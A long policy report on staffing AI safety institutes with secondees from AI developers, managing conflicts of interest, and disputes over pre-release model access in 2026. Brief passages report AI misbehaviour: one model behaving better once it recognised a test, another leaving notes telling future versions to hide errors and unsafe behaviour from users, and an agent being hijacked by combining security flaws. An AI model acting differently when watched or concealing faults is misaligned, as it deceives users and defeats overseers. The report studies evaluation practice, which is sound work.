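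The institute decides what a secondee works on, within the terms of the secondment agreement. Deciding what the secondee may see is harder, because developers share unreleased models with AISI voluntarily. Google, for example, would have good reason to object if a secondee from OpenAI could see its unreleased models.

Institutes can also get similar people without borrowing them. Civil Service World's *Departments to get new freedoms on ‘highly specialist’ appointments* reported on a proposal to let departments hire people with rare skills for up to two years without a full competition. That proposal is now the fourth of the Commission's exceptions. The specialist becomes a civil servant on civil service pay. Such an appointment could be combined with a career break, which the government's *Talent mobility guidance* lists alongside secondments. The developer would pause the researcher's job,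 pay and benefits, and the institute would pay the salary. This would avoid the VAT and the large refund, but the researcher would have to take a pay cut. The researcher would also have much the same divided loyalties as a secondee, because a job would be waiting at the developer.

#### The United States

Federal agencies usually borrow outside experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Act covers state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain non-profit organisations, but not for-profit companies. A computer science professor can therefore spend two years at the US centre while remaining a university employee, but an OpenAI researcher cannot join on the same terms.

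That researcher could become a *special government employee*, who can work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job. Elon Musk had this status in 2025 while advising President Trump and running several companies, including an AI developer. The arrangement gives an agency about half a working year of the researcher's time, enough for a serious piece of work. But the criminal law on conflicts of interest still applies, and without a waiver it would bar the researcher from most decisions that affect the outside employer's finances. That would rule out much of the centre's testing for an employee of a frontier developer.

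Most federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, while OpenAI's cybersecurity post starts at $380,000. A developer can't make up the difference when one of its researchers takes a regular federal job at the US centre, because federal law forbids ordinary executive branch employees to accept a private salary or top-up for their government work. The ban doesn't apply to special government employees, which is why they can stay on a company's payroll.

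Congress has occasionally allowed something closer to the British model. A 2002 law let technology specialists from companies work in federal agencies while their companies paid them, but agencies could start new postings for only five years. The Defense Department now has a similar scheme, but the US centre can't use it because the centre is part of the Commerce Department. The laws behind both schemes bar visiting employees from seeing trade secrets or other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their home company, which would clearly include a rival's unreleased model. That restriction would be a serious obstacle for an AI institute.

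The last American route is a *cooperative research and development agreement*, under which a federal laboratory and a company work on a joint project. The company can contribute money and staff, while the laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay the company. In 2024 NIST used such agreements for a consortium of more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to support its new AI institute. These agreements work well for developing a test method that everybody will use, but are less suitable for judging a particular company's model, because the company is a partner in the work and its researchers still answer to it.

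#### The EU and Japan

The European Commission has a large programme for *seconded national experts*, most of whom are civil servants still paid by their member states' governments. The rules also allow secondments from some other employers, such as universities and research bodies that don't distribute profits, but not ordinarily from commercial AI companies. The EU AI Office can still hire people on fixed-term contracts after they leave AI developers. It can also consult a panel of scientific experts, who by law must be independent of AI developers.

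Japan is more open to company secondments. A 1999 law lets ministries appoint company employees for a few years, with limits on handling matters that concern their own company. But Japan's institute is part of a public agency whose staff aren't civil servants, so it would more likely use an ordinary secondment contract of the kind Japanese companies often make with one another. Pay, supervision and access would then depend on the contract.

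### Who has actually come

There is no well-documented case of a researcher working at one of these four bodies while still employed by a frontier developer, though there may be unannounced ones. In its July advert, AISI says benefits may differ for people who join through "other employment arrangements such as secondments", so it evidently expects to have secondees. It doesn't name them or their employers, and they could equally come from universities, consultancies or other parts of government.

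The industry recruits AISI names are former employees of AI companies. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI and left in 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). From August 2025 she split her time between that job and advising the Prime Minister. She gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons at the end of September 2026, and the Cabinet Office announced that she would become AISI's vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford. Irving accepted his job at AISI in December 2023 and started the following April. Neither was on a developer's payroll while testing models for the government.

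AISI says its staff include "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These are former employees of the companies, not secondees. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, but such an agreement does not necessarily involve seconding staff.

The American examples are similar. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, had left OpenAI three years earlier and founded a non-profit. Collin Burns had worked for Anthropic before he became director, and the White House removed him within days, in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarises a Washington Post report that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked there. If a past job at Anthropic was enough to end his appointment, a secondee still employed by the company would have had little chance.

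The case for industry secondees is mostly a prediction, because the evidence about how industry experience affects an institute comes from people who had already left their companies. That evidence may not apply to secondees, who intend to return.

### What industry experience adds

The most direct benefit is probably better *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. If a model fails to break into a simulated network, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it clumsy tools, poor instructions or too little computing time. In the second case the institute will underestimate the danger, since a determined attacker could fix all three. Researchers from AI companies spend much of their time getting better results out of models, so they are more likely to notice when a score is too low. Irving advised AISI on elicitation, among other things.

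But people can learn much of this without working for a developer. Davies came to AISI from a university and leads the team that got past ChatGPT's safeguards in about six hours. Breaking safeguards is a somewhat different skill from measuring a model's full ability, but the example suggests that institutes shouldn't require candidates to have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Knowledge of how developers train their models is harder to find outside AI companies. AISI's researchers don't receive this information for the top models, so they can't always tell whether a developer's account of its model is complete. Someone who has trained such a model knows to ask whether the version under test is the one the company will release, and whether the model could have seen the test questions during training. A former employee may not be free to reveal how their old company handled these matters, but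 can still recognise an evasive answer.

Industry experience can also make developers take an institute more seriously. In his first days at AISI, Irving helped to get the technical details right in the Seoul commitments, the safety promises that leading developers made at a summit in South Korea in 2024. A mistake could have left companies with a promise that meant little in practice. Engineers plausibly listen more carefully to somebody who has done their job, though the evidence is anecdotal. Institutes also have other sources of credibility. Gold reports that when Microsoft agreed to share unreleased models with the US centre, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the centre offered technical, scientific and national security expertise. Microsoft already employs plenty of engineers, but national security expertise is harder for it to hire.

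The value of industry experience probably varies with the risk. Irving points out that developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a chatbot to make a biological weapon and have defences in place, so AISI can concentrate on breaking those defences. There is much less agreement about how people might lose control of an AI system. Testers have to imagine a system and safeguards that may not exist yet, which is easier for someone who knows how developers build and use agents. A former insider's assumptions could also do the most damage here, because there are fewer facts to check them against.

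None of this proves that industry experience makes assessments more accurate. A good test would give the same model to two teams, one with former AI company staff and one without, and compare their findings. No institute seems to have published such a test. AISI's count of years of experience doesn't measure the quality of its assessments.

### Irving's second thoughts

Irving has described his move from industry twice, and his view changed between the two accounts. In the earlier one, *Why I joined AISI*, he gave two main reasons for leaving Google DeepMind. He thought research on safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that too few senior researchers were doing technical work for governments. He believed that most people at AI companies meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution. He was also uneasy because safety research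 inside a company can help that company advance faster.

At the time, Irving still believed that companies were the best place for most technical safety research. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". Some research is easiest to do inside a developer, such as work that needs full access to the newest models' internals or very large training runs, and people who work there can easily conclude that this is the research that matters. Irving thinks this habit, along with cultural preferences and some groupthink, keeps developers' safety teams within a fairly narrow set of strategies, which he thinks may not be enough.

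Irving had a personal interest in this conclusion, because he was leaving AISI to start a non-profit for alignment research and was encouraging other researchers to apply for his job. He was also writing about research strategy rather than model testing. But he has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI, so he can compare them better than almost anyone, and he was admitting a mistake of his own.

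The same habit could affect risk assessment. A team of former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff might test thoroughly for the dangers those companies already recognise and give little thought to others. Secondees would be more vulnerable to this than alumni hires, because they would expect to return to the same colleagues and the same way of thinking. Irving had spent about two years at AISI when he published his reflections, by which point a British secondee would normally be about to leave.

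The sensible response is to mix people with different backgrounds, which AISI already does to some extent. Its staff come from intelligence agencies and universities as well as technology companies. In 2024 its three research directors were Irving and two academics, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield. Academics can also have ties to industry. Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up.

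### Borrowing, hiring and other arrangements

Secondment is the faster way to get an expert mainly when a researcher wants to help but isn't willing to resign. It avoids an open competition, but the company has to agree to part with someone it needs, the two sides have to negotiate terms, and the secondee has to pass vetting. The specialist exception also avoids the competition, and it needs only the candidate's consent.

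Secondment's disadvantage in continuity is smaller than it seems. A secondee normally leaves within two years, and the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* treats secondments as a typical example of a short-term appointment, but AISI's other senior staff have not stayed much longer. In 2026 alone, its interim director returned to GCHQ, its chief technology officer stepped back from full-time work, and its chief scientist announced his departure. Irving will continue to advise the institute, and Leung is its vice-chair, so AISI keeps some of their knowledge. For continuity, an institute needs good written records and deputies who can take over, whatever contracts its leaders have.

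Fellowships are cheaper and easier to arrange. In early 2026 the UK government announced a group of AI fellows who would spend a year building tools for public services, including transport and national security. Meta provided $1 million for them through the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. Such a fellow doesn't have to work for the donor, so the link to the company is weaker than in a secondment. Even so, a donation from Meta would be a poor way to pay for people who test Meta's models. A year is also rather short if the fellow first needs clearance and has to learn how the institute works.

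Academic placements avoid the largest pay gap, and they are easy to arrange in the United States because universities qualify under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Professors are used to publishing unwelcome results, and universities don't usually sell frontier models. But professors tend to have other commitments. AISI announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but by February it had agreed to work with her in some other way, partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects. Most academics also lack recent experience of training models at a developer's scale.

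Hiring people outright is better than secondment for an institute's core staff. A former employee of a developer brings most of what a secondee would, can stay longer and has no manager at the company to return to. Secondees make more sense for short projects that don't involve judging any developer's model, such as building testing software. British pay arrangements, however, favour secondment. AISI could reimburse a developer £260,000 a year for a seconded researcher, but its own technical pay scale stops at £145,000.

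## Managing conflicts of interest

A researcher seconded from an AI developer still has ties to the company, and a recently hired former employee may have kept some of the same ties. "Conflict of interest" covers four separate problems here, and a rule that solves one may not address the others.

A financial stake is the easiest conflict of interest to see. A tester who owns shares in a developer, or options to buy them at a fixed price, could lose money if a bad test result delays a product. A tester without shares may still be loyal to a developer, because a secondee depends on it for a salary and the next promotion, and an institute's own employee may hope to work there. Someone who tests a company's unreleased model also learns secrets that would be valuable to a rival they work for next. Finally, people who have worked at the same few companies tend to agree about which dangers are real.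 Irving noticed this in himself after he left Google DeepMind, but no disclosure form covers it.

### Declaring and selling

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), formerly AISI's parent ministry, required its appointees to declare their private interests and those of close family members, including any that might only look like a conflict. For example, Matt Clifford, an investor who helped to set up AISI, disclosed in DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* that a relative worked at a research organisation on AI governance and had been on secondment to the ministry. Managers can use a declaration to decide which work to keep a person away from, but it is useful only if they act on it, because declaring an interest doesn't change anybody's incentives.

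Ian Hogarth had investments in several AI companies when he became chair of the body that is now AISI in June 2023, and he remained a partner in Plural, a venture capital firm. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out what he agreed with the ministry's most senior official. He could not hold investments directly related to the institute's work or pass non-public information to his outside interests. He had to stand aside from purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. At Plural, he agreed to stay out of decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope.

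The ministry judged four of Hogarth's holdings to be in scope: Anthropic, the image-generation company Stability AI, and two smaller firms, Conjecture and Lakera, which work on AI safety and security. Including the smaller firms was sensible. A company that sells protection for AI systems may benefit if an institute finds that models are easy to break, so a stake in it could bias a tester towards alarming findings. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, an AI consultancy that the ministry considered out of scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares.

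Shares in a private company can take months to sell, and until then the owner can still profit from what the institute does. Under the terms, Hogarth therefore sold his shares at their June 2023 value, whatever they were worth by the time of the sale. If a holding was worth £100,000 when he became chair and £300,000 when he sold it (the real values aren't public), he would receive £100,000 and the buyer would gain the other £200,000.

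The published summary of the agreement mentions recusal from purchasing but not from testing, so Hogarth could apparently have helped decide how AISI tested Anthropic while he still owned its shares. But the fixed price also meant that he had nothing to gain financially from testing the company leniently.

Clifford got looser terms when he became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. He had to make reasonable efforts to sell his stake in Faculty, at no more than its price when he signed. Under a cap, unlike a fixed price, the owner can still lose money if the company does badly before the sale. He could keep his other AI investments, but he could not add to them or sell any without permission. These restrictions stop an investor from trading on inside knowledge, but not from benefiting when government policy makes the companies more valuable. The ministry relied on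 recusal to address that risk.

### Standing aside

Recusal suits people whose conflict affects a small part of their job. When the conflict is larger, recusal can quickly lose public confidence, as Clifford's later move to Anthropic shows.

In 2026 Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, including AI. On 31 July officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic. They decided he could hold both positions under conditions that included recusing himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026). His new job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the overlap "a clear conflict of interest" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance*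 (2026). On 6 September Clifford decided to resign.

Nobody accused Clifford of doing anything improper. ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. But Anthropic said that ARIA's executives handled those dealings behind an "ethical wall" and that Clifford had no part in them. Both organisations had an interest in saying that this separation worked, so the case is poor evidence about whether recusal works, though it gives better support to the view that officials misjudged what Parliament would accept.

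Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November, under further conditions. ARIA had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was applying them, and could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in the meantime. The agency therefore bore part of the burden of its chair's conflict. Onwurah had asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal. McDonald gave no example in his reply, though he asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the process.

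Clifford also had a more direct connection to AISI, having joined its advisory board in November 2023. The ministry's register still listed that appointment as ongoing in February 2025. McDonald's letter is about ARIA and leaves open whether Clifford was still on AISI's board when Anthropic hired him.

The White House seems to have skipped recusal in the case of Collin Burns, who was removed as head of the US centre in April 2026, though accounts of his removal conflict. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. The Washington Post's anonymous sources, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), said that Burns started work on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials were reportedly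 concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* and Financial Express give the same explanation, but Financial Express took it from the Post, so the repetition adds little support beyond the anonymous sources. The link to Anthropic is plausible but unconfirmed.

If the concern was bias, the government had a milder remedy in federal ethics rules, which normally keep officials out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year after they leave it. Applying those rules to the head of a small testing centre would have been awkward, because a director who had to avoid Anthropic would have missed some of the centre's most important business. In June, for example, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and Fall reportedly took part in talks with the company's executives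 about restoring access to its newest models.

If the White House simply regarded Anthropic as an opponent, no ethics rule could have protected Burns, because selling shares and recusing himself from decisions would not have changed where he used to work. A researcher considering leaving a developer for the US centre now has to guess which companies the White House will be in dispute with next year.

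### Information barriers and second reviewers

Recusal stops people from taking part in a decision, but they may still see the documents. An information barrier also keeps the documents from them, through separate project teams, restricted files and a record of who opened each file.

Barriers that keep secondees away from rivals' models leave small institutes with fewer testers. If an institute has eight people who can test whether a model helps with making biological weapons, and one of them comes from a developer, excluding that person removes an eighth of the team from every test of a rival's model. A barrier can also slow learning, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards sometimes works on another.

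A tester with a conflict of interest can keep working if a second person reviews the tests, but that reviewer needs to check more than the final report. A tester who wants a model to look safer can give it slightly worse tools or stop after the third failed attempt, then truthfully report that the model failed. To catch this, the reviewer should approve the test plan in advance, read the full logs and try to get a higher score from the model. That could take nearly as much work as running the test twice, which would remove much of the benefit of borrowing an expert.

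### Publishing interests

Officials knew about Clifford's plans a month before the public did, and the arrangement ended four days after the news came out. Public disclosure can therefore expose a problem that internal reviewers missed, or at least were too willing to tolerate.

The registers that DSIT published covered members of its boards and committees and people whom ministers appointed directly, so they would not normally cover an ordinary tester or secondee. In March 2026 openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the ministry had taken staff from Faculty, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy founded by the former Prime Minister. The Tony Blair Institute had hired a senior civil servant who led government work on AI, then seconded the person straight back to the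 same job. openDemocracy called this a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from using their connections to lobby old colleagues.

Shone, who wrote the article, also found a Tony Blair Institute employee who had spent 11 months on secondment to the ministry. The employee said on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. He may have exaggerated his role, and the claim doesn't show that he steered the plan towards his employer's interests.

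The civil servant in the first case was Laura Gilbert, who told openDemocracy that she had returned to hand over her team to a replacement. OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* describes her as an Ellison Institute employee who was seconded to the Tony Blair Institute for one day a week and to the ministry for another. A register that listed only her main employer would leave out an important connection, though the arrangement is not improper in itself.

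The government told openDemocracy that its usual propriety and ethics rules apply to all secondees and that it made no apology for bringing in outside expertise. That is a reasonable defence of secondment, but outsiders can't check how officials apply the rules. openDemocracy did not report that any of these people had tested models at AISI, and none of the three organisations is a frontier developer.

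The ministry's treatment of Faculty looks inconsistent. Hogarth sold his shares in the company and Clifford had to try to sell his, yet the ministry accepted a Faculty employee on secondment. Someone who depends on a company for a salary usually has more reason to please it than someone with a small shareholding.

### Jobs afterwards

The prospect of a job at a company can influence an official even if they own no shares in it. Britain's Business Appointment Rules let a department attach conditions to a departing civil servant's next job. The Civil Service Commission says the rules are meant to protect the integrity of government, including from concerns that the hope of a reward might influence officials.

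In practice the conditions can be light. DSIT published its decisions on two officials who joined Anthropic in 2025. A deputy director for international AI policy started 18 days after leaving DSIT. The official could not engage with the UK government for three months and, for a year, could not lobby it for policies that would particularly benefit Anthropic. DSIT's head of AI engineering left on 1 December and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. The engineer could not use privileged information, but the published conditions included no waiting period.

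DSIT (2026) does not identify either official as a member of AISI. Its head of AI incubation, who left to become an engineer at the Tony Blair Institute, is the closer parallel to a departing tester. DSIT relied on a lobbying ban in that case, but such bans do little to protect technical secrets. A ban on using privileged information is more relevant, but it is hard to enforce when the information is remembered rather than written down. DSIT published its decisions only for senior staff, so decisions about most testers would probably never be published.

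Politicians also move to AI developers. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic. In its *Advice Letter*, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments considered both his decisions in office and the information and influence he might offer the company. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, worries that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution, according to The Next Web.

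### Evidence from patents and securities

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI testers favour their future employers, but economists have studied the question in other agencies. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) looks at US patent examiners, many of whom later join firms that file patent applications for inventors. It compares how examiners treated the firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated the same firms.

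Patent examiners granted roughly 10–20% more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest when firms were recruiting. Later patents cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners were approving weaker applications.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to behave differently. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On average, the lawyers who later joined private law firms had been tougher,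 though they found some signs of leniency among a subgroup in Washington.

The likely explanation is that the two jobs reward different behaviour. Law firms want to hire lawyers who have shown they can win, and SEC lawyers show this in public, against opponents who may be future employers. A patent examiner gains less from being strict, because the favoured firm notices a generous decision and hardly anyone else examines the file.

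However, the SEC result is less reassuring than it looks. The study covered only cases the SEC had filed, so it could not detect whether lawyers had avoided bringing others. Better lawyers may also have won more and received more job offers, even if the prospect of a job made no one tougher.

AI testing resembles the work of both SEC lawyers and patent examiners. A tester who breaks a famous model's safeguards in six hours clearly shows their skill to potential employers, much as an SEC lawyer does by winning a big case. But deciding when to stop looking for a dangerous ability is more like examining a patent, because it takes a lot of discretion and few people see it. Publishing test results gives testers a stronger incentive to be tough, since they can then build a reputation by finding problems. From this point of view, the US centre made a mistake when it stopped publishing its assessments.

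Neither study applies fully to secondees. The examiners and lawyers were trying to get jobs, while a secondee already has one, and so has less need to impress employers with a tough result and more reason to avoid annoying their own. On the other hand, a developer would gain less from a favourable AISI report than an applicant gains from a patent, because the report has no legal force, whereas a patent is worth money as soon as an examiner grants it. A clean result could still help the developer to launch a model on time.

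### A secondee with shares in developer X

Suppose a researcher from developer X joins an institute for two years. X has promised her shares now worth £600,000, but they are unvested, meaning she will receive them only if she is still an X employee on certain future dates. The institute asks her to test X's new model, then a rival's.

If she finds a serious danger in X's model, X may have to delay the launch. If that cuts X's value by 2%, her promised shares lose £12,000. The finding may also annoy her managers. If that adds five percentage points to the chance that she loses her job before any of the shares vest, the expected cost is another £30,000. On these invented but plausible numbers, her dependence on X matters more than the share price. When she tests the rival's model, her incentives reverse, because a bad result might help X. She would also learn what the rival's model can do before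 returning to X.

She can't sell her stake, as Hogarth did, because she doesn't yet own the shares. X could replace them with a fixed cash payment equal to their value on the day the secondment began. The amount would then no longer depend on the share price, but X would also have to guarantee the payment even if it later dismissed her, and it still couldn't ensure that her old colleagues would welcome her back.

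| Safeguard | What it does in this case | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Declaration** | Tells the institute about her shares and her job at X | She has the same incentives as before |
| **Divestment** | A guaranteed cash payment can replace the shares | She still depends on X for her career |
| **Recusal** | Keeps her out of tests of X's model and its rivals' models | She has little frontier testing left to do |
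| **Information barrier** | Keeps rivals' files away from her | Colleagues may let something slip |
| **Second reviewer** | Can catch weak testing by repeating part of it | The reviewer may share her assumptions |
| **Publication** | Lets rivals and Parliament object | Outsiders can't see how she runs a test |
| **Limits on later work** | Give a rival's secrets time to go out of date | The institute can't watch what she does at X |

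A waiting period would do more to protect a rival's secrets than to address the researcher's loyalty to X. Much of what she knows about the abilities of the rival's models might be obsolete after six months away from related work at X, given how quickly open models have caught up with closed ones at hacking. Her knowledge of how to get past the rival's safeguards could stay useful for longer. Someone would also have to pay her or find her other work during the waiting period, and X would be unlikely to lend out a good researcher if it meant losing her for two and a half years.

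The institute should not let her test either model. It could ask her to build testing software that several teams will use, and have someone from outside X check her design. Even then, if X has never taken a certain danger seriously, her software may not test for it.

### Problems that recusal can't solve

An institute can have conflicts of interest of its own, separate from those of its staff. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the £27 million fund, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund pays for alignment research rather than tests of OpenAI's models, and the pledge is small compared with AISI's annual budget. But if AISI were about to publish a damaging report on OpenAI, its leaders would know that OpenAI was helping to fund one of their flagship programmes,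 and they could not all recuse themselves. AISI could reduce the problem by accepting such money only in full and in advance, so that a company could not withhold any of it later.

A shared outlook is harder to address because it can persist even with every safeguard in the table in place. The AI Security Institute has national security specialists and academics on its advisory board, which should help if they see test plans early enough to change them. An institute could also ask people who have never worked for a developer to propose tests, and record why it rejects any of them. If a dismissed danger later turned out to be real, the record would show who had dismissed it and why.

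## Getting access to models before release

A tester with no ties to any developer can still examine only what the developer provides. For most frontier models, the company decides which version an institute sees, what information comes with it and how long testing can last.

### Levels of access

Access ranges from what every customer gets to what only the company's own staff see. Deeper access isn't better for every test. The public interface, for example, is the right place to check whether ordinary users can get past the safeguards, because that is what they will use.

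| What the tester gets | What it can help to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Public interface** | Can a user get past the safeguards? | What the model could do without them |
| **Version with safeguards removed** | How much could the model help with a weapon or a cyber-attack? | Whether the released product would give that help |
| **The model's written reasoning** | Did the model suspect a test, or plan to mislead someone? | Anything the model doesn't write down |
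| **Internal weights** | Does the model recognise tests without saying so? Could more training bring out hidden abilities? | How the developer produced the model |
| **Training records and internal documents** | Did training reward bad behaviour? Does the developer follow its own safety rules? | What the finished model can do, which still needs testing |

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Someone who has them can run the model, retrain it and study its internal activity. The weights are the most dangerous thing to share, because a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. An institute doesn't necessarily need its own copy, since its testers can work on the developer's computers. The weights of open models are public, so an institute can sometimes study an open Chinese model more closely than a closed American one.

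Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, show how much a tester can miss by reading only a model's answers. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that the model often behaved unusually well once it recognised a test. It called out the testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time. Because it could also have recognised other tests without saying so, Anthropic looked inside the model. Internal patterns linked to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model talked about being tested much less and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its good results didn't come only from recognising tests. But a tester who couldn't see inside the model could not have worked out how much of the improvement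 was real.

Training records can reveal problems that nobody would think to test for. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An institute that received only the finished model might never have looked for this.

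### What the voluntary agreements cover

OpenAI was one of the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both AISI and the US centre. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a person's behalf. Early access helped the US centre's team understand how the system worked. The team attacked the product again after its release.

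The centre's team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing a successful partnership, but its account also suggests that early access isn't enough by itself, because the team needed time after the launch to realise how serious the flaws were.

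No public rule sets how many days a developer must allow for testing. AISI's findings on Claude Mythos Preview came six days after the model was announced, but this is only a rough guide to how long testing took, because the tests may have started earlier. A short test is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. One successful attack is enough to show danger, but a team that finds nothing in a week might have found an attack given a month.

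Confidentiality is hard to judge from outside. A health minister or a rival company might want to know exactly what AISI found, but the developer will want to protect the secrets of its unreleased product. Contracts with private evaluators give some idea of what developers ask for. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The terms for government institutes may be different, but a similar clause would let a developer delay a warning by arguing about which parts were confidential.

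If a developer declines to share a model, AISI and the US centre can only report the refusal to ministers or the public, or test the model as a customer once it goes on sale. They can't test it as a customer if the developer sells it only to selected customers, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

### The dispute over British access in 2026

Until the summer, AISI had good access to Anthropic's models. After Mythos Preview in April, it tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June, as a British minister later confirmed to the House of Lords. The two models were closely related, and one peer described Fable as "Mythos with guardrails" in the debate of 16 June, which Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces.

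By the time of that debate, the US government had imposed export controls on both models. The controls are confirmed, but some details come from politicians and anonymous officials. One peer said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who wasn't a US citizen. Another said American companies had lost access too, and the minister agreed that the models were unavailable worldwide.

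These accounts are compatible. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, says that the order barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for American AI companies. Anthropic then took the models off the global market for several weeks, presumably because it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. The US authorities reportedly acted because they had found a *jailbreak*, a way around the models' safeguards. The European Commission responded that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners.

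The order did not affect AISI's pre-release tests, which were already finished. But British officials now knew that the US government could cut off access to an American model within hours. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had asked for an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

Trump also signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says he was probably reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. Companies could in principle refuse, but refusing is harder when the government has just used export controls against one of the companies it is asking.

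On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

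AISI had lost access to an important model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that the Cabinet Office also cited the GPT-6 Astra testing when the Prime Minister was asked about Mythos 5.1 in the Commons.

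Anthropic's reason for withholding the model is unconfirmed, but some British officials suspected that the US government had asked it to. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

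The official's explanation fits what happened to Astra, because US testers could have examined it first and still left AISI time to test it before release. Mythos 5.1, however, launched without British testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the refusal reported in September as Anthropic's second in a month, but AISI has publicly confirmed only the one involving Mythos 5.1.

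In October, Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, but this did not clearly end the dispute. The White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model doesn't show that either company had resumed sharing. The announcement did not list every model under test, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan also said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

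AISI had spent three years earning the trust of developers. That helped little when the obstacle was reportedly their government.

### Goodwill or compulsion

An institute that needs a developer's permission for its next test has a reason to go easy on the developer in the current one. It might choose milder words, hold back a finding until after the launch, or stop testing a little early, and outsiders would struggle to detect any of this.

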